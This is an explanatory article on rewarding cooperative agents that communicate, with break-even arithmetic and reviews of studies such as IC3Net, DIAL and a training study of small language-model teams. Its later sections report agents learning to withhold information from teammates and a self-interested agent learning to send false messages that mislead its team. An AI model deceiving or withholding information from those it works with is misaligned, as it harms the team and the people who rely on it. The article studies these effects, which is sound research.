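# Team rewards and group-dependent individual rewards for cooperative agents that communicate

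## The two reward designs and the learning problem behind them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When an agent acts, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, which is a number computed by a formula the designer fixed in advance. Researchers have used the method for driving, sensor networks, robots and video games, and more recently for teams of language models that write to one another while they work.

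When agents share a task, the designer must decide how to reward each of them. With a team reward, also called a shared, joint or global reward, every agent receives the same number, which reflects the whole group's result. The main alternative is a group-dependent individual reward, where each agent receives its own number, which rises or falls with what its teammates do. The choice matters a good deal when agents can communicate, because a message mostly helps its receiver, and the reward determines whether the sender benefits too.

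### What an agent sees and what it maximises

Two searchers, A and B, are in a large building with one target. Each sees only the room it is in. A searcher's own result is 1 if it is at the target when time runs out, and 0 otherwise. A finds the target early, while B is still wandering on another floor.

Communication is useful here because each agent has only a partial view. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019) point out in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a common reward gives agents every incentive to cooperate but does not by itself give them a reason to communicate. Their example is the switch riddle. Each day a warden puts one randomly chosen prisoner in a room with a light bulb, which the prisoner may switch on or off. Any prisoner in the room may declare that everyone has now been there. If the declaration is right, all go free; if it is wrong, all die. Prisoners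 who could watch the room all day would not need the bulb, but none of them knows who else has been inside, so the bulb becomes a way to send messages. A group that agrees on a code beforehand can win.

Language models still perform much worse when information is split between participants. *TeamGym* (2026) builds team decision tasks from legal, financial, medical and software documents and controls which participant holds each pivotal fact. Across eight models and twelve document collections, splitting the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving one model all the information.

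A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations so far into probabilities over its next actions. The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, to the return. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. This is harder with several learners, because A's return also depends on B's policy, which keeps changing while B learns.

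The general model for both reward designs is the partially observable stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, the actions available to each agent, the probabilities with which joint actions change the state, the observations each agent gets, and a separate reward function for each agent. A team reward is the special case in which all the reward functions are identical, which makes the game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

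### How a reward changes behaviour

Many of the systems in this field learn by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly. After an episode the algorithm looks at each action the agent took and changes the network's parameters in proportion to

(return − baseline) × (the direction that makes this action more likely).

The baseline is an estimate of the expected return, such as the average over similar attempts. Suppose attempts from a junction average a return of 0.4, and A turns left there and gets a return of 1. The difference is +0.6, so the left turn becomes more likely. If the return had been 0, the difference would have been −0.4 and the left turn would have become less likely. If A also sent a message in that episode, the same calculation applies to the message.

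*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) applied this to teams of four small language models. It sampled eight independent team attempts at each training problem and used their average team reward as the baseline. If two of the eight succeed and a success scores 1, the baseline is 0.25. Every token (a word or word fragment) generated by any member of a successful team gets +0.75, and every token from a failed team gets −0.25. These values are then divided by the spread of the eight rewards. The positive and negative values cancel out for behaviour common to all eight teams, while behaviour that distinguished the successful teams is reinforced.

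The method does not identify which member deserved the credit. In the search example, a team reward reinforces B's aimless wandering along with A's discovery. This difficulty is known as the credit assignment problem.

### How agents send messages

In the simplest design, sending a message is an action like any other. The designer adds "send 0" and "send 1" to the list of moves, next to "go left" and "go right", and the agent learns from its reward which to pick. RIAL, a system from 2016, works roughly like this. Some later systems, such as IC3Net, add a communication gate, which learns to decide at each step whether to send anything.

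Language models can communicate by writing text. In the system of Jha and colleagues, an agent sends a message by calling a tool with two arguments, a recipient (one teammate or everyone) and a text. A second tool returns unread messages, but agents don't have to read them. Agents never see each other's reasoning, so a finding reaches a teammate only if an agent chooses to send it. Because messages are made of generated tokens like the rest of the model's output, the update that reinforces a correct answer also reinforces the messages written along the way.

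A differentiable channel, by contrast, lets the receiver's training error adjust the sender's network. In CommNet, for example, each layer of an agent's network takes in the average of the other agents' internal vectors, and during training the error passes back through that average into the networks that produced the vectors. DIAL, a method related to RIAL, lets agents send real numbers during training and restricts them to a narrow channel afterwards. In DIAL, both the reward and the error of the agents that received a message correct its sender.

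Zaiem and Bennequin report that DIAL settled on a solution to the switch riddle after about 1,000 episodes, while an earlier algorithm needed about 20,000. They read this as an argument for differentiable messages. That seems fair, but the earlier algorithm had no explicit message link, so the gap also reflects the benefit of having one.

The type of channel affects how much A's reward matters for learning to communicate. If messages are actions or text, A learns to report the target only if reporting tends to raise A's own return. If the channel is differentiable, gradients from B's error change A's messages whatever A's reward is. So in principle even agents with purely individual rewards can learn to send useful messages, as long as those gradients can pass from B to A during training.

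Language models can also exchange internal vectors. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys such methods and treats them as an inference-time counterpart to the learned vectors of CommNet and IC3Net. These methods aim to reuse the models' large pretrained representations, which leaves much less to learn from reward.

### One discovery, several ways to pay for it

Back to the searchers. A purely individual reward scores only the agent's own result, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. With a team reward equal to the average of the two results, both get 0.5. A group-dependent individual reward can take several forms. One is to blend the two numbers with a mixing weight *w* between 0 and 1:

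agent's reward = (1 − *w*) × own result + *w* × group average.

This is the purely individual reward at *w* = 0 and the team reward at *w* = 1. Another form is a headcount bonus, which gives an agent at the target extra reward for each teammate also there.

| Reward design | Only A reaches the target | Both reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward (average of the two results) | A 0.5, B 0.5 | A 1, B 1 |
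| Purely individual reward | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |
| Mixed reward, *w* = 0.5 | A 0.75, B 0.25 | A 1, B 1 |
| Headcount bonus, 0.5 per teammate at the target | A 1, B 0 | A 1.5, B 1.5 |

Only in the purely individual row does A's pay stay the same when B turns up as well. (B can still affect A under that reward, by blocking a doorway for instance. The definition is about the formula, and B's result does not appear in it.)

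A team reward can be calculated in several ways. Jha and colleagues count a team as successful if at least one agent submits the right answer, then deduct a little for the tokens the team used. Under that rule, both searchers get the full success reward as soon as A reaches the target, and B's arrival adds nothing. Jha and colleagues rejected a sum over agents because it gives larger teams a higher reward merely for their size. They rejected an average because it rewards each agent for being right itself, which in their view encourages agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. That reasoning suits a task where one correct answer is enough. If both searchers have to be there to lift the target, an average or a rule that requires both to be present makes more sense.

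Individual rewards for language models can be elaborate. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes agents that hold ratings of several options and have to find the best one. A message earns its sender a reward if it lowers the team's surprisal, roughly how unlikely the correct option still looks to the team. An unsupported lucky guess earns no positive information reward, and neither does faithfully repeating a wrong report. A question is scored by how much a truthful answer from a teammate would help. Each agent also gets a separate reward for its own private answer, so that it learns to use what it hears. In the search example, A would be rewarded for raising the probability that B gives to the target's true location.

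Zaiem and Bennequin describe an experiment by Tampuu and colleagues in which changing the reward rule changed how two learning agents played the video game Pong. The player who loses a point gets −1, and the experimenters varied the scorer's reward between +1 and −1. At +1 the players are rivals, but at −1 they effectively have a team reward, because both lose the same amount whenever one misses the ball. The ball bounced between the paddles about a hundred times as often at −1 as at +1.

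### How the standard survey sorts the rewards

*A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2024) compares 41 systems in which agents learn to communicate. Its guide to building such a system covers rewards first, before who may talk to whom and when. The journal article is the latest version. Utrecht University's record dates it to 6 January 2024 and lists a two-page correction from 16 March.

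Most of the 41 fall under the heading "cooperative", which covers two kinds of payment. Under a global reward the whole team receives one number that takes no account of who contributed what. Twenty systems use only this. Another eleven use local rewards, which can differ between agents, and eight appear with either kind. Zhu and colleagues find three devices in the local rewards:

- The reward depends on the teammates' collective performance, as in IC3Net and the StarCraft system BiCNet.
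- The reward includes a penalty for collisions, as in ATOC and MAGIC.
- Agents share their rewards with other agents. NeurComm and IP do this in networks where each agent communicates only with its neighbours.

Some systems combine the two designs, which are not interchangeable. A collision penalty makes agent B's position matter to agent A, but it gives A no reward when B succeeds.

Individual rewards that don't depend on teammates go under a different heading, "mixed", because cooperative and competitive behaviour can then exist side by side. When two agents in a system called NDQ searched independently, each for its own goal, they learned not to communicate. But in a mixed version of predator-prey, a game in which agents hunt a target on a grid, agents in IC3Net, TarMAC and MAGIC learned to communicate only when necessary. Another heading, "competitive", is for agents that compete for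 limited resources, and has only two systems under it.

Authors use these labels differently. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses "cooperative" mainly for agents with a common reward and calls games with individual rewards mixed-motive. By that usage, a team with a headcount bonus is arguably mixed-motive, while the other review would call it cooperative, so the reward formula is a safer guide than the label.

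The survey also predates most work on language-model teams. *Beyond tokens* points to the 2026 Five Ws survey by Chen and colleagues as an attempt to connect the two literatures.

### The objective and the training reward

Part of the confusion over labels comes from treating the objective and the training reward as the same thing. The objective is what the designer wants from the group, such as the highest total or average of the agents' results. The training reward is what each agent receives while it learns. Zhu and colleagues allow for the difference when they describe a cooperative setting as one with either a global reward or a sum of local rewards that may differ between agents. For a team of fixed size, the sum and the average rank policies identically. The designer of the search team can want both searchers to reach the target, reward each one for its own arrival, and still judge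 the trained team by the average.

Giving every agent the team objective as its reward has a theoretical advantage. The joint policy that is best for the team is then also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. If agents receive different rewards, this is no longer guaranteed, and an agent may gain by abandoning the plan that is best for the team. However, Du and colleagues note that individual rewards are easier to learn from.

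Designers of language-model teams disagree about how to reward agents. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liang and colleagues object that individual rewards require a complex design for each agent, so they treat collaboration as a cooperative problem with a shared reward. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), however, few methods train every agent on the unmodified shared reward. Some train only a planner and leave the workers unchanged, while others estimate what each agent contributed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds a collaboration bonus and a latency penalty to the team's outcome reward. Jha and colleagues compared the two designs directly by training agents on either a team reward or a purely individual reward and measuring team success. The two did about equally well when the agents explored a maze that any of them could solve alone, but individual rewards failed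 when the agents had to pool private numbers.

The team-average model takes the separation furthest. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a slightly more general form of cooperation: each of *N* agents has its own reward function, which it may keep private, and the goal is the long-term return of the mean,

average reward = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *N*.

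The common-reward model is the special case in which all the reward functions are equal, so the mean equals each of them. Suppose the two searchers belong to different companies that won't disclose what a find is worth to them. A knows its own reward is 1 and B knows its own is 0, but neither knows the mean, 0.5, which they are supposed to improve. In algorithms for this setting, agents pass information to their neighbours over a network, often to agree on an estimate of how well the whole group is doing. This communication serves the learning algorithm, whereas a message from A that gives B the target's location serves the search itself.

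## Working out on paper who gains from a message

Before any training run, the designer can calculate in a few lines of arithmetic whether searcher A would raise its own training reward by telling B that it has found the target. If telling B would not raise A's reward, an agent that learns only from its own return will tend to learn to stay silent, however much the team would gain from the report.

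### What a message is worth to its sender

Suppose *N* agents each train on the mixed reward, (1 − *w*) × own reward + *w* × group average. One of them sends a message that raises each teammate's reward by δ and lowers the sender's own reward by *c*. The cost might be battery power, or a step the sender spends transmitting when it could have moved. The group's total then changes by (*N* − 1)δ − *c*, and the average changes by that amount divided by *N*. So the sender's training reward changes by

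value to the sender = −(1 − *w*) × *c* + *w* × [(*N* − 1)δ − *c*] / *N*.

With four agents, δ = 0.2 and *c* = 0.03, the three teammates gain 0.6 between them and the sender loses 0.03, so the total reward rises by 0.57 and the average by 0.1425. The message changes the sender's own reward by −0.03 at *w* = 0 and by +0.1425 at *w* = 1, with each 0.1 increase in *w* adding about 0.017.

To find the break-even point, set the value to zero and multiply through by *N*:

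*Nc*(1 − *w*) = *w*[(*N* − 1)δ − *c*].

Collecting the terms in *w* gives the threshold

*w** = *Nc* / [(*N* − 1)(δ + *c*)].

In the example the threshold is 0.12 / 0.69, so about 17% of the sender's reward has to come from the group average before the sender gains from the message. The threshold rises above 1 when *c* is larger than (*N* − 1)δ, that is, when the message lowers the sender's individual reward by more than it raises the teammates' rewards combined. Silence is then better for the team too, and no mixing weight will make the message worthwhile.

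*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies this blend at scale in a system that played a video game in teams of five, and calls the mixing weight "team spirit".

The threshold assumes that the message helps every teammate. If it helps only one, the sender collects *w*/*N* of a single gain, and the break-even point becomes *Nc* / [δ + (*N* − 1)*c*]. With the same δ and *c*, team size now matters a great deal:

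| Team size | Break-even *w*, message helps every teammate | Break-even *w*, message helps one teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

A mixing weight of 0.3 would therefore support broadcasts in a team of twenty but discourage a private tip to one colleague.

### Estimating the gain and the cost

The formula is accurate only if δ and *c* are, and it is easy to be too optimistic about both. They should include discounted effects over the rest of the episode. If the sender loses 0.03 now and the teammates gain 0.2 ten steps later, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces that gain to about 0.07. The break-even weight in the four-agent example then rises from 0.17 to 0.40.

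Teammates also have to understand the message and act on it. At *w* = 0.3 the example message is worth sending only if they do so more than about 52% of the time, which they won't early in training. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when a receiver misreads a useful message, the sender gets no reward for it and so learns to send it less. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* analyses a simple version of the problem, in which a speaker is in one of two states and can send X, send Y or send nothing, and loses some reward whenever it sends a message. Communication would benefit both agents once they agreed on what X and Y mean. But until then, the speaker loses reward on messages that achieve nothing, and it learns not to send them.

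The calculation should subtract whatever the sender gives up to send the message. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game around this kind of calculation. Each of two agents has a case with a hidden unsafe option that only the other agent can uncover. An agent can either answer a local question worth 0.35 or incur a query cost *k* to uncover the hazard in its partner's case. In one experiment scripted partners always did their part, so the team succeeded if the agent queried and failed if it answered the local question. The payoffs were scaled so that querying earned the agent more when its share of the team's success exceeded 0.35 + *k*. At *k* = 0.10 the agent needs a share above 45%, whereas counting only the query cost would give 10%.

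GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched from answering to querying close to that line across nine query costs, with mean errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 queried more than half the time throughout. Fable 5 queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it easily identified which option had the higher payoff. But in the full game, with live partners, it had almost stopped querying by *k* = 0.15. Malenfant gave the models these payoffs to reason about but did not train them on them, so the results describe how the models behave before such training, not what they would learn from it.

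It also matters whether the agent that pays for a message is the one that benefits from it. Zaiem and Bennequin describe a 2004 study by Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan in which taxi drivers could pay to learn the state of the other cabs. The driver who pays also benefits, so a purely individual reward is enough to make the driver ask whenever the information is worth the price.

### A worked case: calling another predator to the prey

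In the example so far the cost was a fee for sending. The reward formula can also create a cost without any fee, and the predator-prey game of IC3Net shows how. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, put predators with limited vision on a square grid, where they look for a prey that does not move. A predator receives −0.05 for every step it spends searching. Once it reaches the prey it stays there and collects a positive reward at every step, and Singh and colleagues compute that reward in three ways, where *n* is the number of predators on the prey:

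- cooperative: 0.05 × *n*
- mixed: 0.05, whatever *n* is
- competitive: 0.05 / *n*

Suppose one predator is on the prey and a message from it brings in a second. The per-step rewards change as follows.

| Setting | Caller's reward, before and after | Change for the caller | Change for the newcomer | Change for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05, then 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
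| Mixed | 0.05, then 0.05 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Competitive | 0.05, then 0.025 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.05 |

The team gains from a message in every setting, but the caller gains only in the cooperative one. In the competitive setting, the predators on the prey split a fixed reward of 0.05, so the team gains only because the newcomer no longer incurs the search penalty.

Giving the group average enough weight *w* in each agent's reward would make the call worthwhile for the caller in the competitive case, and larger teams need a higher weight. The call raises one teammate's reward by 0.075 and lowers the caller's by 0.025, so the caller breaks even at *w* = 0.6 with three predators and at about 0.83 with ten. The official IC3Net code has a setting, mean_ratio, that appears to be this weight. Its example commands for the two baselines without communication differ only in this setting, which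 is 0 in the individual-reward version.

Anyone rebuilding the game should take the rewards from the paper's text, because the printed formula is wrong in the mixed setting. The formula for the reward on the prey is *n*^λ × 0.05 × |λ|, where λ is 1, 0 or −1 in the cooperative, mixed and competitive settings. In the mixed setting this gives 0, while the text gives 0.05. Dropping the factor |λ| produces the text's values in all three settings. The error does not change the caller's side of the table, but it halves the newcomer's gain from arriving. The appendix also lists 5, 10 and 20 predators for the three grid sizes, whereas the results tables and the code's commands use 3, 5 and 10.

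Per-step sums can mislead when a message changes how long the episode lasts. Singh and colleagues describe an episode as ending when the last predator arrives or the step limit runs out, which is 20 steps on the smallest grid. Suppose two of three predators are on the prey after step 8 in the mixed setting. If the third never finds it, each of the two collects 0.05 for twelve more steps, or 0.60. If their message brings the third in four steps later, the episode stops and each collects about 0.20. The last call, which the table lists as neutral, therefore lowers each one's reward by about 0.40.

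Applied literally, the same rule would mean that the last call lowers the reward in the cooperative setting too, since twelve steps at 0.10 are worth more than four steps. The cooperative predators kept communicating anyway, perhaps because the rule did not apply there or because they never learned in training that skipping the call would earn more.

### What the learned gates did

IC3Net is a useful check on the arithmetic because each agent has a communication gate and trains on its own reward. For this analysis, Singh and colleagues also made the prey a learning agent. It could not move but could send messages, and it received a reward of 0.05 per step until a predator reached it and nothing afterwards. They ran the game on a 5 × 5 grid and recorded how often each gate was open.

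In the cooperative setting, the predators' gates stayed open nearly all the time. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in such tasks so that it doesn't need training. In the mixed setting, the predators sent messages some of the time, when they were needed. In the competitive setting, they rarely sent any, and mostly did so before they reached the prey. A search task in the video game StarCraft gave results similar to these in the cooperative and competitive settings.

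The prey nearly stopped sending messages in every game, as expected from the calculation. A message that brings a predator five steps sooner lowers the prey's reward by 0.25 without any gain in return. In the cooperative game, the prey sent messages at first and took longer to stop. The prey and the predators share one set of network weights, and Singh and colleagues attribute the delay to the predators sending constantly.

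The order of the three settings fits the table well. But a call worth exactly 0 doesn't push the gate either way, so the arithmetic allows almost any behaviour in the mixed setting and doesn't explain why agents there communicate "only when needed". The competitive predators' early messages are even harder to explain. Singh and colleagues note that predators explore faster if they communicate. That is a reason for the group to talk, but an IC3Net agent hears its teammates whether or not its own gate is open, so a selfish predator could listen and say nothing. The training runs may have been too short, or the loss from talking too small, to close those gates completely.

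*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) supports the main pattern with evidence from another game. It varied how much the interests of a sender and a receiver conflicted, and found that they communicated in proportion to how cooperative the game was. Some communication remained even when the two were partly in competition.

### Whose reward trains the message

All of this assumes that the sender's own reward determines what the sender learns to say, which may not be true when the channel is differentiable. Comparing RIAL and DIAL, which Foerster and colleagues introduced together, shows why.

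Both use Q-learning. An agent estimates the expected return of each action, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and corrects that estimate when the reward comes in. In RIAL, an agent keeps separate estimates for messages and moves. It corrects its message estimates using its own reward, and agents do not pass corrections to one another.

Foerster and colleagues give an example of how this can fail even under a team reward. Agent 1 sees a random bit and sends one bit to agent 2. Agent 2 sees another random bit and chooses between two actions. Both agents get +1 if the sum of the two observed bits and the chosen action's number is even, and −1 otherwise. Until agent 2 has learned what the message means, it is right half the time whatever it does, so agent 1's average reward is 0 for either message. Agent 1 has no reason to prefer one message, and it learns nothing. In the formula,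 *w* is 1 but δ is 0.

In DIAL, where the message is a real number *m* during training, the sender's parameters change in proportion to

(receiver's estimated return − actual return) × (change in that estimate per unit of *m*) × (change in *m* per unit of the sender's parameters),

added up over the receivers. The middle factor depends on what agent 2 saw and did. It varies from episode to episode along with the error, so the +1 and −1 episodes no longer cancel, and agent 1 gets a usable signal from the start.

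After training, the channel transmits only whether *m* was above zero. During training, Foerster and colleagues therefore add random noise to *m* and squash the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noise, which they found essential, pushes messages towards two well-separated values that remain distinct after rounding.

In one test, two players each see a handwritten digit and have to tell the other which one it is, sending one bit per step. DIAL's agents invented a binary code for the digits, while RIAL's agents failed to learn. In the switch riddle with four prisoners, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate. RIAL did solve the three-prisoner version, so choosing messages by trial and error can work, but it scales badly. Every agent in these tests had the same team reward, so the senders always had an incentive to be useful, and the gap between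 DIAL and RIAL comes from the training signal alone.

A later variant separates the two influences completely. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each DIAL agent one network for choosing actions and a small second one for writing messages. The team reward trains the action networks. Each message network learns only from corrections from the action networks of the agents that received its messages. If those agents had individual rewards, the message network would presumably still learn to write messages that help the agents receiving them, because its own agent's reward never reaches it directly. The split suits tasks where agents pass on part of what they see, but may not work where they have to discuss strategy.

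#### Content and gate in IC3Net

IC3Net comes close to that situation with rewards that do differ between agents. As in CommNet, receivers average the internal vectors (hidden states) that drive the senders' own moves. Singh and colleagues treat the agents together as several large overlapping networks, one per agent, each trained on that agent's individual reward. B's network includes the part that processes A's observations, so when B's reward is low, the correction runs back through the average and adjusts how A's observations turn into a message. A's own reward shapes the same vector, since A also acts on it.

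Singh and colleagues instead train the gate with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, on A's own reward, so whether A gains from a message affects what the gate learns. In the competitive setting, a predator that has reached the prey can have a perfectly informative hidden state and still learn not to send it. A closed gate also multiplies the vector by 0, which blocks B's corrections, so the content stops improving while the gate is shut.

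A side experiment with IC3Net supports this reading. With individual rewards and the gate fixed open, predators on the largest mixed grid finished in about 50 steps on average, compared with about 52 with a learned gate. A selfish IC3Net agent can refuse to send messages, but the messages sent here were useful to teammates even though no agent had any stake in its teammates' success.

#### When the sender's reward gets into the channel

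It would be a mistake to conclude that a differentiable channel keeps messages honest. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team with such a channel, froze it, and replaced one member with a self-interested agent. They then adjusted that agent's parameters by the sum, over all the agents, of

(direction that makes agent *j*'s action more likely) × (the self-interested agent's return − its baseline).

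The gradient still passes through the receivers' actions, as in IC3Net, but the factor on the right is the sender's. The update therefore strengthens messages that make the receivers act to the sender's advantage.

In one task, six agents explore a grid with obstacles and earn a reward for each cell they are first to enter, so they compete for a fixed total. With messages, the self-interested agent's average score rose from 45.5 to 103.7, while the other five agents' fell from 58.6 to 45.6. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to reconstruct an agent's surroundings from its messages. The reconstructions were true for the cooperative agents and false for the self-interested one. When they let the team resume learning, the team's score rose to 60.8 and the self-interested agent's fell to 32.9. Where the agents did not compete for the same cells, the messages made no difference to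 the self-interested agent's score.

A designer using a differentiable channel therefore has to check whose return multiplies the gradient that reaches the sender. If it is the receiver's, the sender's self-interest can mainly affect the gate, but if it is the sender's own, self-interest also affects the content of its messages.

#### Messages as chosen actions or text

When sending a message is an ordinary action, the sender learns to send whatever raises its own reward. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own private values for the items. The agents could exchange strings of symbols that had no built-in meaning and carried no penalty. Agents trained on their own share reached 75% of the best possible joint reward with messages and 77% without, and mostly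 repeated a single symbol. Agents trained on the sum of both shares, which is the team reward up to a constant, reached 99% with messages and 95% without.

Sending messages carried no penalty, but *c* should also include the possible harm from revealing what an agent values, which a selfish partner can exploit. Leaving out that harm would make both *c* and the break-even weight 0. The harm also affects δ. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, notes that receivers have a reason to stop paying attention when senders say only what serves themselves. Selfish agents did learn to divide the items fairly when they could exchange formal proposals, which bind the proposer if the partner accepts.

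Teams of language models that write to one another fall into the same class. Jha and colleagues apply the training loss only to the tokens an agent generated itself and treat the messages it received as context, so no gradient flows from a message's reader to its writer. In their number-pooling task, each agent holds one private number and some agent has to submit the full list. Late in training on individual rewards, agents that never sent a message were right 4.3 percentage points more often than other agents working on the same problem, but their teams succeeded 6.1 points less often. If an agent's reward were a weighted average of its own success and its team's, these figures would put the break-even weight on team success at 4.3 / 10.4, or about 0.41.

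That number is rough because it rests on an association. Agents whose first turn was interrupted by a teammate's notification fell silent more often than the rest (54% against 16%), so some of the silence looks like distraction. The agents did not seem to be scheming, since only about 1% of the silent agents' turns mentioned reward or credit in their reasoning. Early in training under the team reward, silence also helped the silent agent's own answer and hurt the team, but only the team's loss entered that reward, and the silence went away.

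The designer can also leave *w* at 0 and reward the sender directly for helping. The surprisal reward in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* does this, and gives nothing for a rating that the listeners have already heard. In the four-agent example, the teammates gain 0.6 in total and the sender loses 0.03 by sending the message, so a bonus of just over 5% of that gain would make the message worth sending.

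## Testing in training whether the agents keep talking

The break-even arithmetic predicts whether a reward favours sending a message, but only training shows what the agents learn to do. The most direct test is the comparison of team and individual rewards by Jha and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Their agents could use the message tools under both rewards, in one task that agents cannot solve without messages and another where messages only make the work faster.

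### Pooling private numbers

In the number-pooling task, the private numbers are between 1 and 99 and written as words, and the submitted list must put all four in ascending order. Every agent is a copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. All four agents receive the team reward if any of them submits a correct list, while an agent receives the individual reward only if its own list is correct. The token deduction applies to both rewards.

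The prompt was the same in both conditions and stated that all agents share one reward if any of them answers correctly. This was false for the individually rewarded agents, so anything they learned about their real rewards came from training.

A third set of teams learned by imitation. The model trained on all the text that successful teams had written and none from failed teams. This control tests whether practice and good examples are enough without a reward that compares teams.

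Training lasted 200 updates, each based on 256 team attempts. Jha and colleagues then gave each trained model 32 new problems, six times. The team-reward agents solved 93%, the imitators 35% and the individually rewarded agents 13%. The untrained model solved under 2%.

In the training logs, at least one agent sent nothing in 55% of teams at the start, and most of the other teams exchanged direct messages. Under the team reward, agents first broadcast their numbers repeatedly and then settled on one broadcast each. Early on, teams that already broadcast once each succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that held conversations about the same problem, so comparing attempts at the same problem kept reinforcing the single broadcast. The share of agents that read their inbox before sending their own number fell from 20% to 0.4%.

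Under individual rewards, that share rose to 48%. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so each agent did better by waiting for the others, and many of those that waited never sent anything. By the end, the two least active agents in a team were silent in 39% and 85% of teams. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone would be better off if all contributed but each player gains by holding back.

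The training algorithm probably made withholding messages slightly more attractive. It scored each individually rewarded agent against the average of all 32 agents that had attempted the same problem, including its teammates. If a message helps one teammate to a correct list, that average rises by 1/32, or about 0.03, and the sender's score, which should have stayed the same, falls by that amount before scaling. Nobody has measured how much of the silence this explains.

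Under individual rewards, the agents were learning to withhold their numbers even as their success rate rose from 3.1% to 8.5% during training. The success rate alone would have looked like slow learning, but the problem was visible in the causes of failure. Late in training, 74% of the failed teams in this condition had a member that never sent a message. Under team rewards, 71% of the few remaining failures came from an agent that had all four numbers and wrote one down wrongly.

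### Searching a maze

In the second task, four agents search a 391-room maze for the exit. Each junction has three doors leading further in, and one of the 27 rooms at the far ends is the exit. Every agent explores its own copy of the same maze, so the agents cannot block or see one another. The first to reach the exit solves the problem for the team and ends the episode. A full search can take 780 moves, more than the token allowance usually permits, so agents do better if they divide the branches among themselves.

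These agents were copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they trained on demonstrations by scripted explorers, which announced which branch they were about to take and reported which ones they had finished. Jha and colleagues added two controls: a team that received the team reward but could not send messages, and agents trained alone. At test time, they ran four independent copies of the solo agent and counted a success if any copy found the exit.

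| Training condition | Private numbers solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, messages allowed | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward, messages allowed | 13% | 91% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 35% | not run |
| Team reward, no messages | not run | 70% |
| Solo training, best of four copies | not run | 80% |
| Starting model, messages allowed | 2% | 85% |

The two rewards gave equal results. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of conflict in the maze, since each agent can reach the exit itself and teammates' reports help it do so.

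That explains why agents want to hear reports, but not why a selfish agent would send them. The episode ends when anyone reaches the exit, so at most one agent per team earns the individual reward. Announcing "I'm taking this branch" may help the sender by keeping rivals out of it, but reporting a dead end only helps the others reach the exit first.

The demonstrations probably explain more. The starting model already announced and reported, and it solved 85% of the mazes before any reinforcement learning. Teams that began from the demonstrations kept the same two message templates throughout. The maze result therefore shows that 200 updates of individual reward did not remove a habit the agents already had. No individually rewarded maze team started from the base model, so the result doesn't show whether such agents would have acquired the habit.

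Even with the team reward, teams trained from the base model without demonstrations solved only 14% of the mazes. Independent solo agents, also trained without demonstrations, solved about the same share, 15%.

### Larger teams and the limits of the study

Jha and colleagues trained models in teams of four agents and tested them, without retraining, in teams of up to sixteen. In the number task, agents trained with team rewards outperformed those trained with individual rewards by 85 percentage points with six agents, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. With sixteen agents, every method did badly.

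Pooling gets harder as the team grows because one agent has to collect every number. If each teammate's number reaches a given agent independently with probability *q*, that agent has the whole list with probability *q*^(*N* − 1). At *q* = 0.95, this is 86% in a team of four and 46% in a team of sixteen.

Searching gets easier as teams grow, since each added agent is another chance to find an exit. Communicating teams beat the same number of solo-trained copies by about 9 points with four agents and 7 with six. With eight or more, the lead disappeared because the independent copies found nearly every exit on their own. Messages that save time in a small team may therefore not help a larger one.

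The study covers two tasks, in which either every agent's information is essential or none is. The models are tiny by current standards. Each condition rests on a single training run, and the six repetitions reuse the same trained model, so the error margins don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 93% and 13%, but it could easily hide a difference of several points between the two rewards in the maze. The study compares only mixing weights of 0 and 1, so the break-even weight of about 0.41 that its figures imply is still untested.

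### Earlier experiments on agents with conflicting interests

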